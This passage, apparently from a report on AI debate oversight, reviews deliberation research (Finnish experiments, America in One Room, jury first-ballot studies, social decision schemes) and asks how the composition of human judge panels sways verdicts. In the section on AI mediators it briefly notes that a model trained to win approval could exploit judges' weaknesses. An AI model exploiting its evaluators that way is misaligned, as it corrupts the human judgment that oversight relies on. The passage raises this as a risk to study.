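Opponents of immigration in like-minded groups became more favourable to it, the opposite of what polarization would predict. Their average score rose by 0.67 from 5.05, on a scale from 0 to 14 where higher scores are more favourable. Three weeks later the average was 6.15, and 11 of the 42 opponents had moved to the favourable side of the scale. Supporters in like-minded groups did polarize, becoming slightly more favourable, but the change was barely significant.

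The control group makes this result harder to interpret. Opponents who took part in no discussion also became friendlier, by 0.49 points, and supporters became less friendly by 0.51. This is probably regression to the mean. When people are selected for extreme answers, some of those answers are extreme by chance, so their next answers tend to be milder. The same drift would have occurred in the discussion groups and could have hidden some polarization. Compared with the control group, opponents in like-minded groups became only 0.18 points friendlier, while supporters became more than half a point friendlier, and so more extreme. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a moderated group of opponents need not polarize, but much weaker evidence about supporters.

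Another odd result is that people on both sides became friendlier to immigration. Hostile views are frowned upon in Finland, so some participants may have given the answer that seemed respectable. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the questionnaires were anonymous and opponents of immigration continued to soften their views after they went home. Arguments for tolerance may also be easier to make aloud than arguments against it, as seems to be true of arguments for a large award. If so, a panel's initial lean would not be enough to predict its views after discussion.

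A developer may not be able to screen out the judges who are likely to become more extreme. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) report a Finnish experiment on immigration in which the people who polarized and those who moderated did not differ in social background or in their cognitive and emotional profiles.

### Taking the rules away

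The Turku experiment had no unmoderated groups, so it could not show whether the rules made the difference. Another Finnish experiment, in 2014, tested this by having a moderator enforce rules of discussion in half the groups and only observe in the others. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan* ("Conversations about Swedish"), analysed 187 Finnish speakers who took part, discussing the status of Swedish, the country's other national language and a compulsory school subject. They all received the same neutral information pack and talked for two hours in like-minded groups.

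| Initial view of Swedish | Change with rules and moderation | Change in free discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed (88 people) | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| Favourable (99 people) | −0.03 | +0.37 |

The changes are again measured on a scale from 0 to 14, with higher scores more favourable to Swedish. In free discussion both sides moved outwards, though the opponents' change was small enough to be due to chance. With rules, the opponents moved inwards and the supporters hardly moved. The average change, with outward movement counted as positive, was +0.31 in free discussion and −0.16 with rules.

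Lindell and colleagues assigned people to the two kinds of discussion at random, so their experiment is better evidence for the value of rules than any comparison between separate experiments. But the difference is only about half a point on a 14-point scale. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction, and analysed people individually although members of a group influence one another. They tested the rules and the moderator together, so nobody can tell which of the two mattered. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, reached the same conclusion, but apparently from the same experiment, so their paper is not independent confirmation.

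The Finnish participants started from a balanced information pack, but those who favoured Swedish still became more extreme when they talked without rules. Judges in an AI debate also read a case for each side before they confer. This should give them a less one-sided set of arguments, but it may not be enough to stop a like-minded panel from polarizing.

Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, ran a larger experiment with very few rules for discussion. They recruited 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in England and showed them a five-minute video about a government plan to tighten the asylum system. Most of them then discussed it online for half an hour, in same-party or mixed groups of six to eight. Facilitators stepped in only to keep the conversation going.

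The researchers measured support for the plan on a scale from 0 to 10. Conservatives in same-party groups moved 0.54 points further in favour of it than Conservatives in mixed groups, and Labour supporters in same-party groups moved 0.65 points further against it than those in mixed groups. Another 66 participants watched the video but had no discussion, and on the combined scale they did not differ significantly from the mixed groups. This suggests that the gap arose because same-party discussion made people more extreme, rather than because mixed discussion moderated them. Compared with no discussion, same-party discussion moved Conservatives about 0.69 points further in favour and Labour supporters about 0.89 points further against, though these two estimates are rough because the no-discussion group was so small.

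### Same-party estimates of facts

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, obtained nearly the opposite result. They asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects where partisan bias was likely. Participants could see the estimates of others in their network and revise their own, but they did not argue about them. The estimates became more accurate even in single-party networks. They also moved closer to the other party's estimates, although the two parties had no contact.

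People can improve an estimate by looking at equally biased ones, probably because those with better estimates revise them less. Suppose the correct answer is 5 and three people say 5, 8 and 11, an average of 8. If each moves halfway to the average, the average stays at 8. But if the one who said 5 knows the subject and doesn't move, the new answers are 5, 8 and 9.5, and the average falls to 7.5. When this happens in both parties, both averages approach the truth and therefore each other.

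These results count against the idea that people always become more extreme when they learn their allies' views. Becker says in George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* that the results are limited because the participants were motivated to be accurate. Researchers would need further experiments to learn what happens in a group that wants to stir up controversy.

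### Question, rules or form of exchange

The Turku experiment, which included factual questions as well as opinions, gives some support to the idea that discussion corrects facts and polarizes values. Correct answers rose from 43% to 63%, about equally in like-minded and mixed groups, though the gains came on questions that the briefing had covered. The researchers also asked for two figures that the briefing had left out, the unemployment rate among immigrants and the benefits an unemployed immigrant receives. Opponents of immigration did not give more exaggerated figures after talking to other opponents, which is evidence against the idea that like-minded people reinforce one another's mistakes.

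But the kind of question can't be the whole explanation. The Turku groups and the English groups both discussed immigration policy, yet the Turku opponents did not polarize. Both kinds of group in the 2014 experiment discussed the status of Swedish, but only the free discussions made people's views more extreme. It also isn't enough for the answer to be a number. Punitive damages are numbers, but they have no correct value, and discussion made them more erratic.

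The rules are the best-supported explanation, since the 2014 experiment changed them and kept the question the same, but they are probably not the only difference that matters between Turku and England. The English participants had half an hour instead of more than three hours, and no balanced briefing. Hobolt and colleagues also grouped people by party, whereas the Finnish researchers grouped them by opinion on one issue. Nobody told the English participants how the groups were formed, but 77% of Conservatives and 94% of Labour supporters in same-party groups agreed that most of their group voted the same way. If people conform to the typical member of their side, they would do so more readily among people they recognize as fellow partisans than among strangers who share a view.

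The effect of the form of exchange is harder to assess because the partisan networks differed from the other groups in several ways at once. Their questions had correct answers, the participants wanted to get them right, and they exchanged numbers instead of arguments. An experiment could separate these differences by letting like-minded judges see one another's ratings on a moral question without discussing it.

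The result would probably depend on which judges revise their ratings least. On a factual question, these tend to be the judges who know the answer, but on a moral question they may be the ones with the most extreme views. If the four judges again start at 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the judge at 9 doesn't move while the others go halfway to the average, the average rises from 7.25 to about 7.5. Something like this happened among the Turku supporters in like-minded groups, where the moderates became 0.67 points more favourable and those with the most favourable views didn't change.

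## When does discussion between opposed sides moderate views?

Putting opponents in the same group does not by itself make them more moderate. In the English experiment on asylum policy, Labour and Conservative supporters who talked in mixed groups were not significantly more moderate afterward than people who had no discussion. Deliberative polls also bring opponents together, but they add balanced information, trained moderators and days of discussion. Their organizers often find that the two sides' views are closer at the end than at the start.

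### How a deliberative poll works

The organizers begin with a stratified random sample. They divide the population into categories, such as age groups and regions, and draw people at random from each so that the sample resembles the population. Everyone in the sample fills in a questionnaire before seeing any material. Where possible, a control group fills in the questionnaires and does nothing else.

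The organizers write a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee of people with different views checks it for balance and accuracy. The participants then meet, usually for a long weekend. Because the organizers assign them to small groups at random, most groups contain people from both sides. A moderator takes each group through the arguments, asks whether there are any more, and avoids hinting at her own opinion. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, everybody answers the original questionnaire again in private. The groups never take a show of hands, and nobody asks them to reach a common position.

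In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain why they expected this procedure to bring opposed parties closer. Many people form their political views after hearing mainly one side, so a fair hearing of the other side gives them arguments they have never had to answer. People also try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their views to others. Finally, research on prejudice suggests that contact reduces hostility between two sides when they meet as equals and cooperate on a common task with an institution's support. Choosing questions for the experts gives each discussion group such a task.

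The same researchers cite earlier deliberative polls that tested parts of the process separately, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. A judge who reads an AI debate alone may therefore be less likely to change their mind than one who also discusses it with an opponent. Little and Nunnari's experiments suggested instead that having to argue brings out partisan bias, but their subjects had to defend an assigned side. Participants in a deliberative poll have no side to defend and can raise arguments they don't accept.

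### Republicans and Democrats in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room, and 523 completed it. The research organization NORC recruited them and a control group of 844. The participants met in groups of about 13 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend.

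Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. To qualify, a proposal had to have at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. In each party, a majority of the members who took a position also had to be on the same side of the scale as those at their party's extreme.

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The researchers count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, including one where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. They count 20 when they compare the changes with those in the control group, whose views hardly moved. On the 21 less divisive proposals, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

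On 21 of the 26 proposals, only one of the two parties moderated, by the researchers' count. Republicans' average support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, while Democrats, who already opposed the idea, fell from 3.30 to 2.39. The Democrats had polarized, but the gap between the parties still narrowed from 3.75 points to 2.33 because the Republicans moved further. On a $15 minimum wage, the Democrats moderated, from 8.31 to 6.34, while the Republicans became slightly more opposed.

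On all 26 proposals, the distance between the two parties' most extreme members shrank significantly more among participants than among people who stayed at home. The change was therefore more than the move towards the middle that people with extreme ratings tend to make even without discussion, as the Turku control group did.

The participants also came to dislike the other party less. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose by 13 points to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose by 14 points to 35. Neither rating changed noticeably in the control group. Ratings rose most among people with the most extreme opinions. Republicans who had given extreme answers on at least 16 of the 26 proposals rated Democrats 24 points higher afterwards, though there were only ten of them.

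### Later events and lasting effects

The Stanford researchers repeated the exercise online in 2021, on climate and energy, with 962 participants and a control group of 661. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that participants' opinions changed significantly, compared with the control group, on 22 of the 27 most divisive questions. Almost all the changes favoured doing more about climate change. On many questions, Republican support rose from about 35% to 55% or more, so the parties converged mainly because Republicans moved towards Democrats. Democrats moved towards Republicans on nuclear power, which they came to support more.

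In 2023, 582 registered voters discussed democratic reform online, according to NORC's *America in One Room*. An event in Philadelphia followed in June 2025, with 175 Pennsylvania voters and a control group of 502. Its results, reported in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025), were more mixed than those from Dallas. Support for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion rose from 30% to 69% among Democrats and from 42% to 72% among Republicans, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 3. The parties moved apart on grants to help rural hospitals hire staff, with Democratic support rising from 89% to 97% and Republican support falling from 83% to 72%, while overall support stayed at 85%. Even so, the share of participants who said they respected opposing political views rose from 72% to 91%, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political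 Divides, Reduce Polarization*.

The format has since spread to other subjects and audiences. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a national poll on AI regulation that the lab held in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The lab also partnered in a programme of policy discussions before the 2026 midterm elections, described in Stanford FSI's *NextGen Roundtable*.

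The changes of opinion from Dallas did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. Across all the subjects, the small remaining change disappeared when the researchers compared it with the control group's. Most of the added warmth towards the other party had gone too.

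In October 2020, a year later, however, participants intended to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Participants had been slightly more liberal from the start, but a model that accounted for their initial opinions and party still underestimated their support for Biden, mainly among people with middling scores. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the weekend made people follow politics more closely and connect their votes with their views on policy. A large swing to one candidate does not show that the two sides had stayed closer together.

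The researchers point out that it is not a serious problem for a public consultation if changes in opinion fade later, because the consultation records what people think while the arguments are fresh. The same is true of judges who vote immediately after a debate. But a developer can't expect the members of her judge pool to stay moderate for a year after one weekend of discussion.

### What happens inside the groups

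Views can converge across a whole event while some of its small groups become more extreme. Luskin and colleagues looked for this in 21 deliberative polls from Britain, the United States, the European Union, Australia, Bulgaria and China. They had data on 372 groups and counted each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601 cases.

Besides polarization and homogenization, they measured what they call domination, where a group's average opinion moves towards the initial average of its more advantaged members. They counted men, people with above-median education and people with above-median income as advantaged. The measure is based only on how opinion moved, so a group can show domination even if its advantaged members said very little.

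| Change in the group | Share of cases | Average change on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions became more alike (homogenization) | 59.5% | 0.013 smaller standard deviation |
| Average moved towards the nearer extreme (polarization) | 45.4% | 0.022 towards the middle |
| Average moved towards the men's | 46.4% | 0.008 towards |
| Average moved towards that of the better educated | 44.7% | 0.013 away |
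| Average moved towards that of the better paid | 48.5% | less than 0.0005 |

If discussion had no tendency in either direction, each share would be about 50%. Apart from some slight homogenization, the figures are close to that, even though the typical participant's answer shifted by about a fifth of the scale and the typical group's average by about a tenth.

If smaller sides had usually given way to larger ones, far more than 45.4% of the cases would show polarization. Suppose eight people rate a proposal 0.8 and four rate it 0.2, for an average of 0.6. If the four adopt the majority's rating, the average rises to 0.8, which counts as polarization.

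Luskin and colleagues infer that the participants were mostly weighing arguments rather than conforming. The data are consistent with that, but would look much the same if each group had followed its best speaker, who could be on either side. A developer with only one panel can also take less reassurance from the averages, since nearly half of the cases polarized and she can't know beforehand whether hers will.

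### Who came and what they read

Most of this evidence comes from people who organize deliberative polls. James Fishkin directs the Stanford lab that organizes them and is a co-author of both papers on the Dallas event and of the study by Luskin and colleagues. Independent researchers might have chosen different proposals or a different test of success, though that is no reason to dismiss the results.

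People invited at random to a deliberative poll can decline, so those who attend are not a random sample. According to Luskin and colleagues, the groups most likely to be missing are men, the young, the less educated, people on the margins of society and those least interested in the subject. The share of people with no more than a high school education was 11 percentage points lower among the Dallas participants than in the control group. A control group cannot fully correct for self-selection, because its members agreed only to answer questions, while the participants agreed to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers.

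Fishkin and colleagues checked whether the participants were unusually open-minded. Before the event, participants and the control group gave almost the same answers when asked whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons and were thinking clearly. This makes self-selection less worrying, though what people say about their opponents in a survey may not predict how they behave when they meet them. The problem is even smaller for a developer, because her judges will also be volunteers.

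The organizers also choose the proposals and the briefing material, and opinion on some subjects moved almost entirely in one direction. Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position on all five divisive immigration proposals, and nearly every change at the climate event favoured more action. The researchers reply that participants in Dallas moved to the right on economic questions. Democrats' support for a government-funded bond for every newborn child, for example, fell from 62% before the discussion to 21% after it. The briefing therefore can't have favoured the left on everything, but it could have leaned left on immigration and right on spending. A stronger test would have rival teams write separate briefings and compare the results of discussions that used each one. In an AI debate the two systems supply the arguments, so the developer would have less influence over the material,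 but she would still choose the question and its wording.

Participants may also guess what the organizers hope to see and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. After a weekend devoted to mutual respect, somebody who still rates the other party at 10 out of 100 might feel that she has missed the point. Even on a private questionnaire, which her neighbours won't see, she may want to give a fitting answer. Comparison with the control group doesn't remove this effect, because that group didn't attend the event. The doubt applies most to the thermometer ratings and less to the policy ratings, since it is hard to see which view of a Pacific trade agreement would have pleased the organizers.

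### Is a moderate opinion a better one?

Deliberative polls are meant to find out what people would think if they had considered a question properly. Luskin and colleagues call this a person's full-consideration attitude, the opinion she would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe it. On this view, discussion improves her opinion if it brings it closer to that attitude, which may be in the middle of the scale or at one end.

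Suppose two judges rate a claim 9 and 3, and both would rate it 9 if they understood it fully. If they settle on 6, they have converged, but the first judge's rating is now less accurate and the second judge's has moved only halfway to 9. Their average rating is still 6, so a developer who uses the average has gained nothing. She may even be worse off, because she no longer sees the disagreement that might have prompted her to look more closely.

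The climate event provides some evidence that people learned as well as converged. Participants came to agree more with four factual statements about climate change, and those who had been most sceptical of climate policy changed the most. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that people whose beliefs or worries about the climate strengthened more also moved further in favour of action. This is consistent with new information changing their policy views, but they may instead have adopted the beliefs and the policies together because both belonged to the side that was gaining support.

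When judges agree on a value question, there is no known answer to check their agreement against. A developer could, however, run the same kind of mixed discussion on debates that do have known answers and see whether the judges converge on the correct one. If they converge just as readily on the wrong one, their agreement on value questions deserves little trust.

### Confident moderates

Policy proposals mix facts with values, and some of the opinion change in deliberative polls may come from facts about cost or effectiveness. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Joaquin Navajas and his colleagues (2019) tested more purely moral disagreements with live audiences in two countries, 3,288 people in the first study and 582 in the second. Each person privately rated how acceptable a controversial action was and how confident they were in that rating. They then tried to agree on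 a rating in groups of three.

The groups that succeeded often contained a person who held a moderate view with high confidence, along with people who held extreme views with less confidence. Navajas and colleagues call the first kind of person a "confident gray". Confident grays had the most weight in their groups' final ratings, and the researchers think these people mediated between the extremes.

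A person may give a moderate rating because she doesn't know what to think, or because she has thought about the matter and sees merit on both sides. Only the second kind of moderate is likely to persuade anyone. A developer who wants a mediator on her panel would therefore need to ask candidates how sure they are as well as where they stand. But the experiment doesn't prove that adding a confident moderate would produce agreement, because the researchers did not assign people to groups by confidence. People who hold extreme views with little confidence may agree more easily, whoever else is in the group.

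Judges in a debate also can't settle on a middle position, as these groups did. Three people who rate an action 2, 5 and 9 can agree on 5, but they have no middle answer to choose if they must say whether the action is acceptable.

### AI systems as mediators

An AI system can also mediate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had small groups of people in Britain write down their opinions on a political question. A language model then drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support. The participants criticized the draft they liked best, and the model revised it. Over 5,700 people took part. They preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and their positions tended to converge.

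These participants did not talk to one another, so the experiment separates the effect of seeing a common statement from the effect of facing an opponent. But people can approve the same statement and still disagree about what to do. Supporters and opponents of a handgun ban might all endorse a statement that public safety and personal liberty both matter, without any of them changing their vote. Training a model to win approval also rewards it for writing such statements, and a debate panel that relied on the model would be exposed to one more AI system that could exploit the judges' weaknesses.

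Stanford's online platform gives AI a smaller part. At the 2021 climate event, it ran 104 groups of about ten people by video. It limited each contribution to 45 seconds, prompted people who had not spoken, and stepped in when somebody was uncivil. It asked the members whether they had covered the arguments well enough to move on, and it wrote no statement for them. The participants rated it at least as highly as people at other events had rated human moderators. A developer could afford to use the platform with many panels, and it doesn't need to take a position on the question under debate.

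### From private opinions to a verdict

Deliberative polls measure changes in private opinion, but a panel of judges has to return a verdict. A judge's opinion can become more moderate, or more extreme, without changing the judge's vote. Before the discussion in Dallas, the Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings were on opposite sides of the midpoint on all 26 divisive proposals. Afterwards, they were still on opposite sides on 17 of the proposals, judging by the averages that Fishkin and colleagues report.

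Where the researchers give the percentage of each party in favour, the table shows how much an imaginary panel's verdict would have depended on its members' party. The calculation is the same as for groups A and B, and it counts everyone who doesn't support a proposal as voting no. The last column compares a panel of three Democrats with a panel of three Republicans. The first three proposals come from Dallas and the others from Pennsylvania.

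| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap in the chance of a yes verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US as children | 89% → 95% | 36% → 61% | 67 → 33 points |
| Fund a bond for every newborn | 62% → 21% | 15% → 5% | 62 → 11 points |
| Rejoin the Pacific trade agreement | 66% → 88% | 23% → 62% | 60 → 28 points |
| Defend Taiwan | 30% → 69% | 42% → 72% | 17 → 4 points |
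| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers | 41% → 69% | 9% → 29% | 34 → 57 points |
| Give hiring grants to rural hospitals | 89% → 97% | 83% → 72% | 4 → 19 points |

On the first four proposals, discussion would have cut the effect of panel composition by half or more. This did not require both parties to moderate: Republicans became even more opposed to the bonds for newborns, but so many Democrats turned against them that panels drawn from either party would almost always have rejected them.

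The visa proposal suggests that discussion can warm people to the other side's view without narrowing the gap between panels. Republican support more than tripled, yet the gap grew from 34 points to 57. Democratic support rose from a minority to a clear majority, so a majority vote among three Democrats would probably be yes, while three Republicans would still usually vote no. With only 175 participants in Pennsylvania, chance could account for some of this widening. The table also covers only a selection of proposals, so it can't show how often discussion reduces the composition effect.

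These calculations assume that people who knew they were deciding something together would have voted as they did on a private questionnaire. Luskin and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They think that trying to reach a collective decision may tempt members to go along with whichever view is gaining support, and that stating preferences publicly during the discussion may have a similar effect. Deliberative polls are designed to avoid both. A developer can copy part of that design by banning shows of hands and collecting the final votes in secret, but her judges will still know that their votes produce a verdict. Luskin and colleagues leave open how much of the difference between deliberative polls and other kinds of discussion comes from the absence of any pressure to agree. To find out, an experimenter could give similarly mixed groups the same briefing and moderators, but require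 only half of the groups to finish with a binding vote.

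## Why does a panel's first majority usually win?

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 American criminal trials to reconstruct each jury's first ballot, then compared it with the verdict. The side that led on the first ballot nearly always won. *Jury Research in America* puts the share at about 90%, citing Kalven and Zeisel's study and two others. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that discussion hardly affects the result: "it brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined".

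Later figures are similar. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Juries convicted 89% of the time when a large majority, such as eight of twelve, favoured conviction on the first vote, and acquitted 87% of the time when a large majority favoured acquittal.

If panels in AI debates behave the same way, discussion among the judges will seldom change the verdict when a developer has seated too many judges from one side. But a first majority can win for several reasons, some less worrying than others.

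### Does the side for acquittal have an advantage?

Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, report that in early experiments with mock juries, a faction favouring acquittal was more likely to prevail than an equally large faction favouring conviction. This is probably because the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so jurors who want to acquit only have to sustain one such doubt.

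Evidence from real juries is mixed. Devine and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, found no sign of this leniency in 79 Indiana trials, and the 89% and 87% in Waters and Hans's data are almost the same. Kerr and MacCoun suspect that researchers have misinterpreted such results. Comparing large majorities is a weak test, since they nearly always win whichever side they are on. Reversals, in which a jury's verdict goes against its first majority, more often end in acquittal than in conviction. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2003), in *The Hung Jury*, counted 11 acquittals among 89 juries that began with a strong majority for conviction, and 3 convictions among 71 that began with a strong majority for acquittal. With so few reversals, chance could account for the difference.

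Jurors who favour acquittal also seem more willing to hold out. Waters and Hans found 167 jurors who would have acquitted when most of the jury wanted to convict, and 35% of them refused to give way, leaving the jury unable to reach a verdict. Of the 184 who would have convicted when most wanted to acquit, only 12.5% held out in this way. A developer could create a similar asymmetry by telling judges to reject a claim unless the case for it is clear. The side arguing against the claim would then need fewer judges at the start to win.

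### Before the first ballot

Kalven and Zeisel's conclusion goes further than their evidence, because jurors can influence one another before they vote. Sandys and Dillehay (1995), in *First-ballot votes, predeliberation dispositions, and final verdicts in jury trials*, interviewed 142 people who had served on felony juries in Kentucky. The first ballot predicted the verdict well, but some persuasion had probably occurred by then. Waters and Hans asked jurors when their jury first voted, on a scale from 1 (at the beginning of deliberation) to 6 (at the end), and the average answer was 3. About a fifth of the jurors said they had not leaned either way until deliberation began, and almost a quarter changed their minds during it.

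The strength of the evidence may also help explain why the first majority usually wins. A strong case convinces most jurors in the courtroom, and may convince the rest once somebody explains the part they missed. The first majority would then win even if nobody cared how many people were on each side. To isolate the influence of numbers, an experimenter would have to give the same case to juries with different initial splits.

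Final votes can be misleading too. Waters and Hans asked jurors what they would have decided as "a one-person jury". For 351 of them, about a tenth, the answer differed from the jury's verdict or, where the jury hung, from the majority's view. Thirty-eight percent of the juries had at least one such juror. Of these 351 jurors, 269 went along with the majority and 82 held out. Some who went along may have been describing the view they held before their colleagues persuaded them, so we can't tell from these figures how many conceded against their own judgment. A developer who already records private votes before the judges meet can avoid most of these problems by collecting private votes again after the verdict.

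### Social decision schemes

In 1973 the psychologist James Davis proposed the social decision scheme, a table that gives the probability of each group verdict for each initial split of votes. A researcher who knows how often individuals vote each way can calculate how often each split will occur by chance, multiply by the probabilities in the table, and add up the results to predict how often groups will reach each verdict.

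Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, compare several schemes for how members' views become a group decision. In the majority scheme, the larger side always wins. Under proportionality, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the members. Under equiprobability, every side with at least one supporter has an equal chance. Under "truth wins", one member with the correct answer is enough to persuade the others.

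The table applies these schemes to a panel of five judges, each of whom has a 60% chance of favouring yes before discussion. The last four columns give the probability that the panel ends with a yes.

| Judges for yes at the start | Chance of this split | Majority | Proportionality | Equiprobability | Truth wins, if yes is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
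| 4 | 25.9% | 100% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 100% | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All splits together | 100% | 68% | 60% | 53% | 99% |

If the correct answer is no and truth wins, the panel says yes only when all five judges start out wrong, which happens 8% of the time. So the same five judges could say yes anywhere from 8% to 99% of the time, depending on the discussion.

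According to Kerr and colleagues, majority schemes have the widest support in experiments, including those with mock juries. Equiprobability has fitted only a few unusual tasks, and they know of no research in which a group strictly followed proportionality. But a scheme only summarizes a discussion's outcome, so the majority scheme fits equally well whether the minority was persuaded, got tired or was ignored.

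### Is there an answer one judge could demonstrate?

Whether a group settles on the right answer or the majority's answer depends largely on the question. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleague Alan Ellis set out four conditions under which one member can demonstrate the right answer to the rest. The group must share a system for deciding what counts as correct, such as the rules of arithmetic, and must have enough information to find the answer. The member who has the answer must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it, and the others must be able to recognize that it is right. If these conditions are only partly met, the member with the right answer may need at least one ally.

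Laughlin contrasts problems of this kind with matters of judgment, where the group has no agreed standard of correctness and so goes with the majority. Kerr and colleagues count many ethical and political questions as matters of judgment. That seems right for the part of the handgun debate that weighs safety against liberty, because a judge who puts liberty first can't prove to a colleague who puts safety first that liberty matters more.

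Other parts of a moral debate can meet the conditions. If one judge has misread a table of crime figures, another can show her which ratios to compare. She still has to be willing to recognize the correction, and Kahan and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that she will be if it goes against her side. A developer could separate these parts by asking the panel to settle disputed facts before it votes on the moral question. Discussion is more likely to overturn a mistaken majority on the facts, although correcting the mistake may not change anyone's final vote.

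A wrong answer can also be easy to demonstrate, because persuasion depends on the standard the group accepts. Kerr and colleagues point out that Galileo's inquisitors thought it plainly correct that everything revolves around the earth. Kerr and colleagues also report data from an experiment by Scott Tindale and colleagues on the conjunction error, the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. Members of four-person groups first answered alone. The group then gave the wrong answer in 58% of the 65 cases where three members had been right and one wrong, and in 69% of the cases where members had been evenly divided.

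A principle that everyone on a panel holds may work in the same way. Suppose most members of an all-A panel initially vote no on a claim, and then one member points out that a belief central to group A implies yes. Her colleagues may switch without much argument, because she has demonstrated the answer by their own standard. A judge from group B would not accept the demonstration. The initial majority would therefore lose on the all-A panel but might win on a mixed one, so the verdict would still depend on which groups the judges belong to.

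### When a panel magnifies a bias

Kerr and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared individuals with groups on 15 kinds of bias. Groups were not consistently more or less biased than individuals, even though members can point out each other's mistakes. Groups magnified the bias somewhat more often than they reduced it or left it unchanged, but none of the three results predominated, and seven of the biases had only one study each. The researchers used social decision schemes to explain why the results might vary so much.

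They define one common type of bias as a change in judgment caused by information that should make no difference, such as the defendant's looks in a criminal trial. They exclude differences between kinds of judge, such as the composition effect, but the arithmetic is the same because it depends only on how far the judges' voting probabilities differ between two conditions.

Suppose five judges vote independently and the majority decides. If each votes yes with probability *p*, the panel says yes with probability

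*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)².

The three terms are the chances of five, four and three yes votes, and their sum is the chance of a yes majority. The sum is 50% when *p* = 50% and 68% when *p* = 60%, so in a close case a bias that moves each judge by 10 points moves the panel by 18. In a clearer case, where the bias moves each judge from 80% to 90%, the panel moves only from 94% to 99%.

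On a five-judge panel, one judge's vote changes the result only if the other four are split two against two. When each judge has a 50% chance of voting for a given side, this happens 37.5% of the time. A small shift in every judge's probability then shifts the panel's by 5 × 37.5%, or about 1.9 times as much. At 80%, the other four are tied only 15% of the time, and the panel's probability shifts about 0.8 times as much as each judge's. A five-judge majority magnifies small biases when each judge's probability is between 24% and 76%, and reduces them outside that range. With eleven judges, the panel's probability shifts 2.7 times as much as each judge's at 50%, but the majority magnifies small biases only between 29% and 71%.

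The decision scheme can reverse this pattern, as the same two biases show.

| Decision scheme | Each judge moves from 50% to 60% | Each judge moves from 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Panel moves from 50% to 68% | Panel moves from 94% to 99% |
| Proportionality | Panel moves from 50% to 60% | Panel moves from 80% to 90% |
| Equiprobability | Panel moves from 50% to 53% | Panel moves from 66% to 80% |

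American presidential elections magnify small differences in a similar way. In 1992 Bill Clinton beat George Bush by about 6 percentage points in the popular vote but, as Kerr and colleagues note, by 37 points in the electoral college, where the winner of a state normally takes all its electoral votes.

The distinction between close and clear cases may also explain a conflict in jury research. Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller concluded in 1978 that juries are generally less affected by biasing information than individual jurors, but most other studies found the opposite. According to *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999), the theory implies that Kaplan and Miller's conclusion should hold only when the case is relatively extreme.

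Developers want debate for questions that are hard to settle, and judges will often be closely split on these. If developers test a panel mainly on questions with clear answers, replacing some of the judges may hardly change its verdicts. But the same panel's verdict may still depend heavily on who its members are when a moral question divides the pool of judges.

The calculation assumes that a bias changes only the judges' initial votes. Kerr and colleagues also consider cases where it changes the discussion. A judge in a minority might argue hard about a tax but concede quickly on a subject where disagreement looks disloyal, so the panel would need a different decision scheme for each subject. On the American appeals courts, the gap between panels was wider than independent votes could produce, so the panels evidently did more than count their members' votes.

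### Requiring everyone to agree

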